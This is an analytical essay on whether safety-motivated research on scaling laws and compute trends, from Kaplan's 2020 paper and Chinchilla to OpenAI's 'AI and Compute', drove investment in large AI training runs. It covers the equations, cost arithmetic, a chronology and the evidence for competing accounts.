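# Did safety-motivated research on AI scaling and timelines guide investment in AI?

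## The question and the steps from a forecast to an investment

Scaling research measures how much AI systems improve as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. Some of the people who did the early work on language models worried about the dangers of advanced AI and wanted to forecast its arrival so that they and others could prepare. Investors can use the same kind of forecast to estimate what their money will buy, and investment in AI rose steeply in the years after the first results came out. Some critics, several of whom share the worry about AI, think the forecasts helped bring about the advances they described. Other people think the money would have come anyway once AI products began to sell.

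### What training is and why it costs money

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets their values. A computer runs text through the model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The computer compares the prediction with the actual next token, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats the process with more text. For the largest models, training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

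The arithmetic consists of a very large number of simple operations. Researchers count them in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total for its whole training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper at the centre of the dispute, approximates this total as about six operations per parameter for every token of training text, with two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections.

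Training a small model with 100 million parameters on 1.5 billion tokens of text, roughly ten thousand novels, takes 6 × 100 million × 1.5 billion = 9 × 10^17 FLOP. A hobbyist could do this at home in about 25 hours on a gaming graphics card that sustains ten trillion operations a second, using a dollar or two of electricity. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training compute, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same graphics card would need about 1.6 million years.

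Developers can't wait that long, so they run huge numbers of chips in parallel and must pay for the chips, the buildings and the power. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, with $1 billion to $10 billion projected for the next generation. Most of that money is spent before anyone can test the finished model, so a way to predict the result beforehand is valuable to whoever funds the run.

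### Loss, scaling laws, compute trends and timelines

Researchers learned to predict a model's loss, which is its average prediction error on a large body of text that it did not see in training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its error is a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the token that followed. The penalty is about 3 for a probability of one in twenty, about 0.7 for one half, and zero for certainty.

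A scaling law is a fitted equation that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and training compute. In the version that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, as long as the model does not run short of data. Ten doublings, which make a model about a thousand times larger, therefore reduce the loss by roughly 40%. *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI*, from an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, explains the idea to lay readers in terms of money, saying that simple formulas predict how much performance a larger investment will get you. This is a fair explanation except that the equations predict loss, and a lower loss does not translate at any fixed rate into useful abilities, still less into revenue.

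A compute trend records what developers have chosen to do. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. It also reports that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, and that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.5 times as much performance each year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives roughly five, so most of the growth in training compute comes from larger budgets and a smaller part from cheaper computing. Anyone who extends the compute trend into the future is therefore forecasting, among other things, how much investors will agree to pay. This is circular, because investors can read the forecast.

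A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. The level that gets most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One common way to build a timeline is to extend the compute trend, use scaling laws to argue that the extra compute will keep improving AI, and then judge how much improvement would be enough to reach the chosen level. Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose, reasoned this way in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It concluded from the rapid growth in compute and the scaling laws that AI might match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. Scaling laws predict loss, but forecasters have to judge what level of loss would correspond to human-level work.

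### Three accounts of what moved the money

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) at up to $828 billion in 2026, for data centres, chips and other infrastructure. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the total for the first four companies is nearly three times what it was two years earlier. Only part of this spending is for training, because much of the equipment runs finished models for customers. Epoch AI also notes that a lot of the world's AI computing power is not held by the leading laboratories.

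The strong form of the claim under test is that scaling research removed the doubt that had been holding back investment on this scale. The blogger henryaj makes this claim in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. He belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has given much of its attention to AI risk. He writes that a few effective altruists worked out scaling laws early, and that this "derisked pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into training runs". He thinks nobody would have been willing to fund runs of that size otherwise. But he also admits that what would have happened without the research is unknown, and that perhaps it would all have happened anyway. This is a large admission, because the strong form of the claim depends almost entirely on the answer to that question.

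The weak form holds that the research hastened spending that was already coming, or redirected it, for example from other kinds of AI to large language models. Anthropic's account of its own origins fits this version better. Several of its founding team developed scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which they describe as "justified in part by these results". Anthropic also gives an earlier reason. In the mid-2010s, some of the team had noticed that larger systems were consistently smarter, and had guessed that training compute was the main ingredient. By this account, the scaling laws made an existing hunch precise, which may still have mattered when someone had to approve the spending.

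The rival claim is that products and profits drove investment, and the timing of the largest increases supports it. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity the industry added each quarter grew at a rate of roughly six times a year in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its sales grew enormously in between. Investment also depends on future sales, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply cut their investment in scaling if revenue fails to appear.

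Existing profits cannot fully explain this spending, however. Of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total, all but Microsoft spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. They are spending on a belief about the future. That belief may rest on scaling research, or equally on last year's sales growth or the fear of falling behind a competitor. The spending figures alone are not enough to distinguish these reasons.

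The strong claim and the rival claim can both be partly true, though their supporters sometimes treat them as incompatible. ChatGPT grew out of the GPT-3 line of models. If scaling laws persuaded OpenAI to pay for GPT-3, they also contributed to the product that later attracted other investors. The argument then depends on a fairly small number of decisions between about 2018 and 2022, when the sums were modest by today's standards and there was little revenue to point to. Those decisions are where the research had its best chance to influence investment.

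### The five links

For safety-motivated research to have guided investment, five things must be true.

1. The work had a safety motive. Testimony bears on this, above all what the researchers said at the time about why they studied scaling. The introduction to Kaplan and colleagues' paper gives only a scientific reason, the wish to learn what the performance of language models depends on, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.
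2. Decision-makers saw it. Fundraising papers, published analyses that cite the work, and the client and funder lists of forecasting groups can establish this. So can laws that contain a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. A legislator who writes a number of FLOP into a statute has certainly met the idea, though a legislator is not an investor.
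3. It changed what they believed. Here the useful evidence is insiders' recollections and the histories of influential essays whose readers say they were persuaded. People also like to cite research that agrees with them, so a citation proves less than it seems to.
4. The belief changed what they spent. A pitch to investors that sets a scaling argument beside a sum of money is good evidence, as is a fund that someone created to act on a timeline. An event study, a statistical test of whether prices moved unusually when a piece of news came out, can look for the same effect across a whole market.
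5. The spending would not have come as soon without it. Comparisons between companies do most of the work here. If several companies had the same finding and spent heavily at quite different times, then something besides the finding set the date.

The strong claim requires all five steps, and the last must show that investment would have come much later without the research. The weak claim requires only a short delay, or that the money would otherwise have gone to another kind of AI. If a step fails, the conclusion depends on which one. If the safety motive was weak, the research may still have guided investment, but safety researchers would bear no special responsibility for it. If the counterfactual fails, safety researchers told investors something they would soon have learned from another source.

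### Chronology, 2017 to 2026

- December 2017: Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, publish evidence that error falls predictably as training data grows.
- May 2018: OpenAI publishes "AI and Compute", an analysis of growth in the training compute of the largest models.
- July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI.
- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws for language models.
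- May 2020: OpenAI publishes its paper on GPT-3.
- September 2020: Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shares a draft timeline based on training compute.
- 2021: Epoch AI begins work.
- May 2021: Anthropic raises $124 million in its Series A funding round, a figure from Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*.
- March 2022: DeepMind publishes the "Chinchilla" paper, a revised scaling law.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
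- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- October 2023: A US executive order sets a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.
- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, publishes the essay series "Situational Awareness".
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview, its first reasoning model.
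- January 2025: OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan.
- April 2025: The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes the scenario "AI 2027".
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.
- February 2026: Anthropic's valuation reaches $380 billion, again according to Dubach.
- October 2026: Five technology companies' spending plans for the year reach as much as $828 billion.

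## What a scaling law tells someone deciding how much to spend

Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find out what a model's loss depends on. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that only encode the vocabulary. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The team also varied the models' proportions, making some deep and narrow and others shallow and wide.

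A model's proportions had very little effect on its loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. The loss depended mainly on the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of training compute, and a company can buy more of all three.

### Three power laws

The loss follows a power law in each of the three quantities, so multiplying a quantity by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by another fixed factor, wherever on the curve you start.

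- Parameters (N), with plenty of text: loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- Tokens of text (D), with a large enough model: loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- Training compute (C), divided as well as possible between model and text: loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

The unit in the third equation is the petaflop/s-day, about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The useful information is in the exponents, because the large constants depend on how the developer splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

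The third equation matters most to someone paying for a training run. Using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89, and using a hundred times multiplies it by about 0.79. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. If the price of computing stays the same, going from a $1 million run to a $10 million run cuts the loss by about 11%, and so does going from $100 million to $1 billion. Returns diminish steeply, as the paper acknowledges. A reader who saw only this curve could reasonably have concluded that large models were a poor investment.

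The trends were attractive because they were regular, holding over more than six orders of magnitude without bending at the upper end. A company could therefore train a few small models cheaply, fit a line to their losses and use it to predict the loss of a model that cost a hundred times more. It could also extend the early part of a training run's loss curve to estimate its final loss.

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the scaling laws held, and they warned that without one it was hard to know when to rely on them. Their equations also contradicted each other at large scale, because the loss predicted from compute eventually fell below the lowest loss possible with the slowly growing amount of training text. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, used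 about 3,600 by the usual approximation. So in 2020 the published equations gave fairly good grounds for paying for GPT-3, but much weaker grounds for paying for a training run a hundred times larger.

### How to divide a budget, and what the first answer cost

Parameters and tokens of text both use up training compute, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended the bigger model, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." In their fit, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is training compute. By that fit, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and give it less than twice as much text.

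Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that this was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and estimated in three ways how best to divide compute between model size and training text. In the easiest method to follow, they set nine compute budgets, trained models of several sizes with each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. That size fell in the middle, because small models had too little capacity and large ones used up the budget before they had seen enough text. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at almost the same rate, with exponents of 0.49 and 0.51. The other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.46 and 0.54. With ten times the compute, the best model should therefore be about three times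 larger and trained on about three times as much text.

The third method produced an equation for the loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never perfectly predictable. The second is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on too little text. DeepMind's largest model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a size penalty of about 0.05 and a text penalty of about 0.25. Gopher had trained on too little text, and adding parameters could have lowered its loss by at most about 0.05.

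To test this, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. A panel of forecasters had expected the best models to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind had only these two runs at large scale and had also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, which by itself improved results somewhat.

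The discrepancy had two main causes. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to a model's parameters as training proceeds, and a run reaches its best loss only once the adjustments have become small. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the earlier team used one schedule for all its runs and measured losses partway through, when the adjustments were still large. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their length. Most of the models in the 2020 study were also very small, many below 100 million parameters, and the best division shifts towards smaller models as compute grows.

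The largest models of 2020 to 2022 were far too big for the text they had seen:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens suited to about that size, by Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.7 trillion |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.9 trillion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 11 trillion |
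| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

The equation also implies that, with a better division of compute, Gopher's predicted loss could have been reached with roughly a quarter of the compute used to train it. This figure depends on disputed fitted values. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed DeepMind's data, found problems with the estimates and their confidence intervals. The even division does not depend on the equation, since the other two methods reach it separately.

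Developers also kept paying for the error after training. The computing needed for each answer is proportional to the model's size, so a model four times too large costs about four times as much to run as one of the right size. Kaplan and colleagues had already calculated that a model could be as small as 0.6 times the ideal size for only 20% more training compute, and they pointed out that a smaller model is useful when running costs matter. A company that expects heavy use has good reason to train a smaller model for longer than even the DeepMind results recommend.

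The published findings had therefore encouraged spending but also misdirected it, steering developers for about two years towards adding parameters when more training text would have improved their models more. The case for spending was at least as strong after the correction, because each dollar of compute could now achieve more. Text also became a much bigger item in the budget. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens and 221 times Gopher's compute.

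### From trial and error to a costed project

The fullest published argument that scaling laws attract investment comes from Anthropic. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) write that scaling laws "de-risk investments in large models". Five of the ten people who wrote the 2020 paper also wrote this one. These five had seen from the inside how a laboratory used the laws, and they were running a company that needed investors to find large models attractive.

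The paper argues that machine learning experiments usually give noisy results, and that a research project can absorb an unlimited amount of money for an uncertain return. A scaling law lets a developer work out in advance what resources a given loss will take, then compare the cost with what the result would be worth. This makes building a large model more like an engineering project with a cost estimate. The paper adds that this may make the spending easier to justify inside a large institution, where somebody has to defend the budget to non-researchers.

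An appendix lists how developers use scaling laws. They can estimate the lowest loss they can reach with a given budget, and judge whether scale alone might produce an ability that smaller models lack. They can check whether a new design still helps in large models, and assign their engineers to scaling if it doesn't. If a large model's loss is higher than the law predicts, the model probably has a bug. Developers can also compare models of different sizes fairly, and may find, for example, that a rival's new method helps no more than making the model 10% larger. Most of these uses save money on a project already approved, and only the first two help much in deciding whether to approve it.

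In a second appendix, Ganguli and colleagues describe a commercial case in which the scaling trend was a reason not to spend. They asked language models to predict people's film ratings from a description of each person and their earlier ratings. Recommendation systems do this task, and they are worth a lot of money to companies that sell or stream things. The typical error fell smoothly as the models grew, from 1.06 points on a five-point scale to 0.94. Predicting each film's average rating gives an error of 0.98, and the best specialised systems reach 0.82. By extending the trend, the team found that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match those systems, more than 4,000 times as many as GPT-3. They concluded that building one might never be worth the cost, though a model trained specifically for the task could have given a different result.

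A scaling law can discourage investment as well as encourage it. It makes the return on a project clearer, and whether people then spend more depends on what that return is and what they believed before.

### When better information changes the decision

An example with invented numbers shows why the earlier belief matters so much. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and brings in $250 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The company breaks even on average when the chance of success is 40%, because 40% of $250 million is $100 million.

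Now suppose the company's managers think the chance is 30%. They expect to lose $25 million on average, so they turn the project down. A scaling law then leads them to raise their estimate to 80%. They now expect to gain $100 million on average and go ahead, so the research caused the investment.

Managers at another company already put the chance of success at 60%. They expect to gain $50 million, so they would go ahead without the research. The same research raises their estimate to 80% and doubles the expected gain, but they still make the same decision. They might start sooner or pay for a larger run, which is the kind of effect the weak form of the claim describes.

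The strong form therefore requires decision-makers who were below their break-even point before they saw the research, and we cannot tell from an equation whether they were. Two people in the same company may have been on different sides of that point, such as a researcher who was already convinced that scale works and a finance director who was not.

The example also treats success as a single event, but at least two things must go right. The model must reach its target loss, and customers must then pay for what it can do. A scaling law does little to resolve doubts about whether customers will pay. Suppose the chance that they will is 50%. If a scaling law raises the chance of reaching the target loss from 60% to 95%, the overall chance of success rises from 30% to about 48%, and the project becomes worth doing. But if the chance that customers pay is only 40%, the project would just break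 even even if the model were certain to reach its target loss.

### Loss, abilities and revenue

Ganguli and colleagues argue that a developer can calculate the return on a model only if some economically valuable output improves smoothly with the loss. Where no such output is known, the developer can use the scaling law to calculate the project's cost but has to guess its income.

Their own examples show how the condition can fail. Loss fell smoothly as GPT-3 and Gopher got larger, but their scores on some tasks jumped. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8% of the time and the full 175-billion version 80% of the time. Someone who had measured only the small versions would have had no reason to expect that the full model could add. Gopher's results on MMLU were similar. All its versions below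 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the full model scored 60%.

The paper responds that businesses can rely on averages. A search company cannot predict which queries a better model will improve, but it can expect an overall improvement across millions of them. This is convincing for a company that already has a search engine and earns money from every query. It is much less helpful to a start-up without a product, which has to guess what the model will be good for before it can work out who will pay. Abrupt gains make income harder to forecast, but they also give an optimist a reason to think that the next model will do something valuable that nobody has measured yet.

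Kaplan and colleagues, who did the most to make loss predictable, had raised the same doubt in 2020. They said it would be important to find out whether lower loss improved performance on useful language tasks, and suggested that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes.

### Reinforcement learning

The early scaling laws describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have put much more compute into a later stage called reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Much of recent models' skill at mathematics, programming and long tasks comes from this stage, so someone deciding how much to spend would want a scaling law for it too.

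In late 2025 there was no settled one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, called the practice "more art than science". Working mainly at Meta and several universities, they used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to look for regularities. They measured the share of problems a model solves, and found that it follows an S-shaped curve better than a power law:

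share solved = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that delivers half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at the ceiling.

Scores level off partly because of how they are measured, since no model can solve more than 100% of a set of problems. But most of the ceilings were well below 100%, and they depended on details of the method. In one comparison, doing the last step of the model's calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A company that had scaled up the less precise version would have paid more and more to approach 52%. Some methods that led at small scale also fell behind at large scale. In the pre-training work, by contrast, design details had hardly mattered, which was a large part of why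 spending on scale looked safe.

With a stable method, the curve did predict well. The team fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly forecast the result at 100,000. This helps someone decide whether to continue a run, but the forecast reaches only twice as far as the data, whereas the pre-training laws covered many powers of ten. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, and most of the work was on mathematics. Khatri and colleagues did not study how reinforcement learning scales with model size and pre-training compute, leaving that for later work.

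*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found a power law for mathematical reasoning that predicted how efficiently larger models would learn, though the advantage of size shrank as models grew. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pre-training loss consistently performed better after reinforcement learning, and that this relationship became tighter as more compute went into reinforcement learning. If this holds for the largest models, the older scaling laws remain largely useful to someone deciding how much to spend, because they predict how good a starting point for reinforcement learning the money will buy.

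*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested scaling laws outside language models, on systems that learn to play two video games. Its fitted laws correctly predicted results with up to a hundred times more compute. They predicted a rating based on relative skill much better than the raw game score, so even in a simple game, predictability depends on what is measured.

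The results that give the most reason for doubt concern tasks outside the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave the same mathematics training to models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The team then fitted two kinds of curve to the early part of training and used them to predict the later part. The reliability of the predictions depended on the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test. An accurate forecast for mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to the value of a product that has to do many other things.

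Developers scaled up reinforcement learning without waiting for a better scaling law. Khatri and colleagues report that compute for it rose more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. The companies may have had private forecasts, but these increases still count against the idea that large spending needs a published scaling law. They are weaker evidence about the early decisions, because the companies had products on sale and competitors to keep up with when they made these increases, and OpenAI had neither when it paid for GPT-3.

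### The difference between a motive and a decision

The theory explains how a finding about loss could turn a rejected project into an approved one, and under what conditions, but it cannot establish that this happened in any particular company. Ganguli and colleagues write that many institutions began building large models in response to the predictability of scaling laws and the commercial uses of the models. Their evidence is a timeline in which a burst of models of GPT-3's size appears about a year after GPT-3, from companies in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States. But those companies had also just seen GPT-3 work, and the paper lists prestige and scientific curiosity among the motives for building such models, so the timeline cannot show which motive was strongest.

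The mistaken advice about model size is better evidence of influence, because companies could have discovered a correct finding separately, whereas a shared mistake is more likely to have a common source. Hoffmann and colleagues say that the 2020 paper led the field to train ever larger models, and that many developers followed it and GPT-3's set-up in using about 300 billion tokens. One of these models was Gopher, from their own laboratory. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also says that the advice led to large models such as GPT-3.

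This is evidence about how developers divided their budgets, but it doesn't explain the size of those budgets. Some developers may also have copied GPT-3's recipe without thinking much about the equations behind it.

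## OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute and who used it

In May 2018, before OpenAI had published anything on scaling laws, two of its researchers, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, measured how fast the compute used in the largest training runs had grown since 2012 and posted the result on the company's website. *AI and compute* (2018) gave some reasons to think the trend would continue, but it had no equation for loss, so nobody could have used it to predict how good a particular model would be. Both men later moved to Anthropic, where they helped write the 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues on how scaling laws reduce the risk of investing in large models.

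### How Amodei and Hernandez measured the trend

They chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. The earliest was AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The latest were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play Go and other board games.

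For most systems, OpenAI used the published design to work out how many operations the network needed for one training example, then multiplied by the number of examples. Where the design wasn't clear enough, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and a guess at the fraction of that speed the developers had achieved, usually a third.

Both methods work for AlexNet. Its developers had run two gaming graphics cards, each capable of 0.00158 petaflop/s, for five to six days, so the hardware estimate is 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33. The arithmetic estimate starts with 1.2 million images × 90 passes through them × 0.75 billion steps per image. Amodei and Hernandez doubled this because each step contains a multiplication and an addition, and tripled it to cover the corrections as well as the prediction. After rounding, they got 0.0058 petaflop/s-days from the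 hardware and 0.0054 from the arithmetic. The estimates differed more for some other systems, such as a Google project that trained 12,800 small networks in search of a good design, where they were 31 and 22. Amodei and Hernandez aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a quantity that was growing so fast.

Amodei and Hernandez found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months (OpenAI's original 2018 figure was 3.5). AlphaGo Zero had used about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. At the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, compute would have grown only sevenfold over the same period. Better chips explained part of the difference, but Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were "willing to pay the economic cost".

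The sample included only heavy users of compute, so it could describe only them, and Amodei and Hernandez were open about this. They listed several important results that had needed very little compute. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, roughly 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero. The chart was therefore a poor guide to where the returns were. It showed that some projects used a great deal of compute, but the biggest users were systems that played board games.

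### A safety argument with prices attached

Amodei and Hernandez gave safety as the reason to pay attention to the trend. They wrote that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains made it "critical to start addressing both safety and malicious use of AI today".

OpenAI's argument that the trend could continue, however, relied partly on economics. The hardware for the largest training runs cost "in the single digit millions of dollars" to buy. Most neural-network computing was used to run finished models, so companies could repurpose or afford much larger fleets of chips for training. Start-ups were also designing chips specially for AI. The world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds, which left plenty of room for growth. OpenAI concluded that the trend could continue for several more years "if sufficient economic incentive exists".

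This showed that the record training run was cheap for a large company. Companies have since used up much of the room for spending to grow. xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and $7 billion worth of hardware, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year, about the figure OpenAI gave in 2018 for the whole world's hardware budget.

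But Amodei and Hernandez gave no figures in the post for how much performance improved with compute. They said only that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many areas. A manager who doubted that a large model would work could see from the trend that others were spending more each year, and might worry about falling behind, but could not see what the extra money had bought.

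In November 2019 OpenAI extended the analysis back to 1959. Before 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law. The booms and busts in AI funding hardly showed in the figures, but the figures left out expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules), which had attracted a lot of the early money. OpenAI also made its only direct request for funding here, asking policymakers to consider paying for more academic research, since the computing required was making some kinds of AI work expensive. In a footnote, it said it had already made this case to Congress and had proposed shared computing clusters to NIST, the US standards agency.

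### Two early objections

In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), published that July, Ryan Carey calculated what it would cost to continue the trend. The compute in the largest run was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. If the trend continued, in about 3.5 to 4.5 years a run would cost $20 billion, roughly a year's research and development budget at Amazon or Google. In five or six years it would cost $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Even if special hardware made computing a thousand times cheaper, the trend would last only three or four years longer.

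Carey also asked how far AI would get before the trend in compute became unaffordable. One rough milestone is the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. The median published estimate was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. But the estimates ranged from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, so it's hard to know what passing the median would mean.

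In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel (2018) questioned whether the trend was good news for AI. He argued that people who already know how much AI has improved, and then learn that compute has grown much faster than they thought, should conclude that each unit of compute produced less progress than they had assumed. He noted that in most fields people treat fast-rising inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend ever more on research for the same number of new medicines. An investor who accepted this argument would have lowered their estimate of the return on a large training run after reading OpenAI's post.

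*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, replies to Garfinkel. Its author treats an AI system's capability as its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. If we know the capability precisely, learning that a system used more compute means its algorithms are worse than we thought. If we can judge capability only roughly, it may instead mean that the system is more capable than it looks. The author conceded that Garfinkel's reading was probably the right default. Neither had a measurement of how much extra compute improves performance. Kaplan and colleagues provided one for language models in 2020.

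### What happened to the trend

The trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. A training run that matched the trend in 2021 would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

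Developers had not reached the limit that Carey described, and companies could have paid for much larger training runs in those years but chose not to. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million, about the same as Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero and less than a thousandth of what Carey thought a technology company could afford.

Lohn and Musser (2022), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, nevertheless expected cost to be decisive. *AI and Compute*, their report, which reused OpenAI's title, extended the 3.4-month doubling trend at constant prices. On that projection, the largest training run would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the amount of computing that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the GDP date would move only to May 2027. They also saw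 obstacles in the supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of them. They expected the trend to break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month trend could not last, but their broader forecast did much worse. They expected future progress to come far more from efficient algorithms and specialised applications than from massive increases in compute, and they advised the US government to develop and attract talent rather than simply outspend its rivals on computing. Over about the next three and a half years, developers increased the compute in their largest runs several hundredfold. Lohn and Musser had thanked Jared Kaplan for comments. Kaplan co-founded Anthropic and was first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper. He presumably knew the argument that cost would soon slow the growth of large models, but his company went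 on building them.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found that training compute had doubled about every 6 months between 2010 and 2022. For OpenAI's period alone, it found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so Amodei and Hernandez had not miscalculated. Their estimate of growth was so high because the period was short and ended with DeepMind's Go programs, which used exceptionally large amounts of compute.

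Sevilla and colleagues preferred to divide the models into two trends. Training compute for ordinary systems doubled every 5.7 months. In late 2015 a few large companies began to train models that used about a hundred times more compute than the rest, and compute for these models doubled every 9.9 months. Fitting one line through both groups makes the jump between them look like fast growth. The team admitted that it had first picked out the large models by eye and chosen a statistical rule afterwards, so the division is debatable. If the division is right, corporate budgets jumped more than two years before OpenAI's post.

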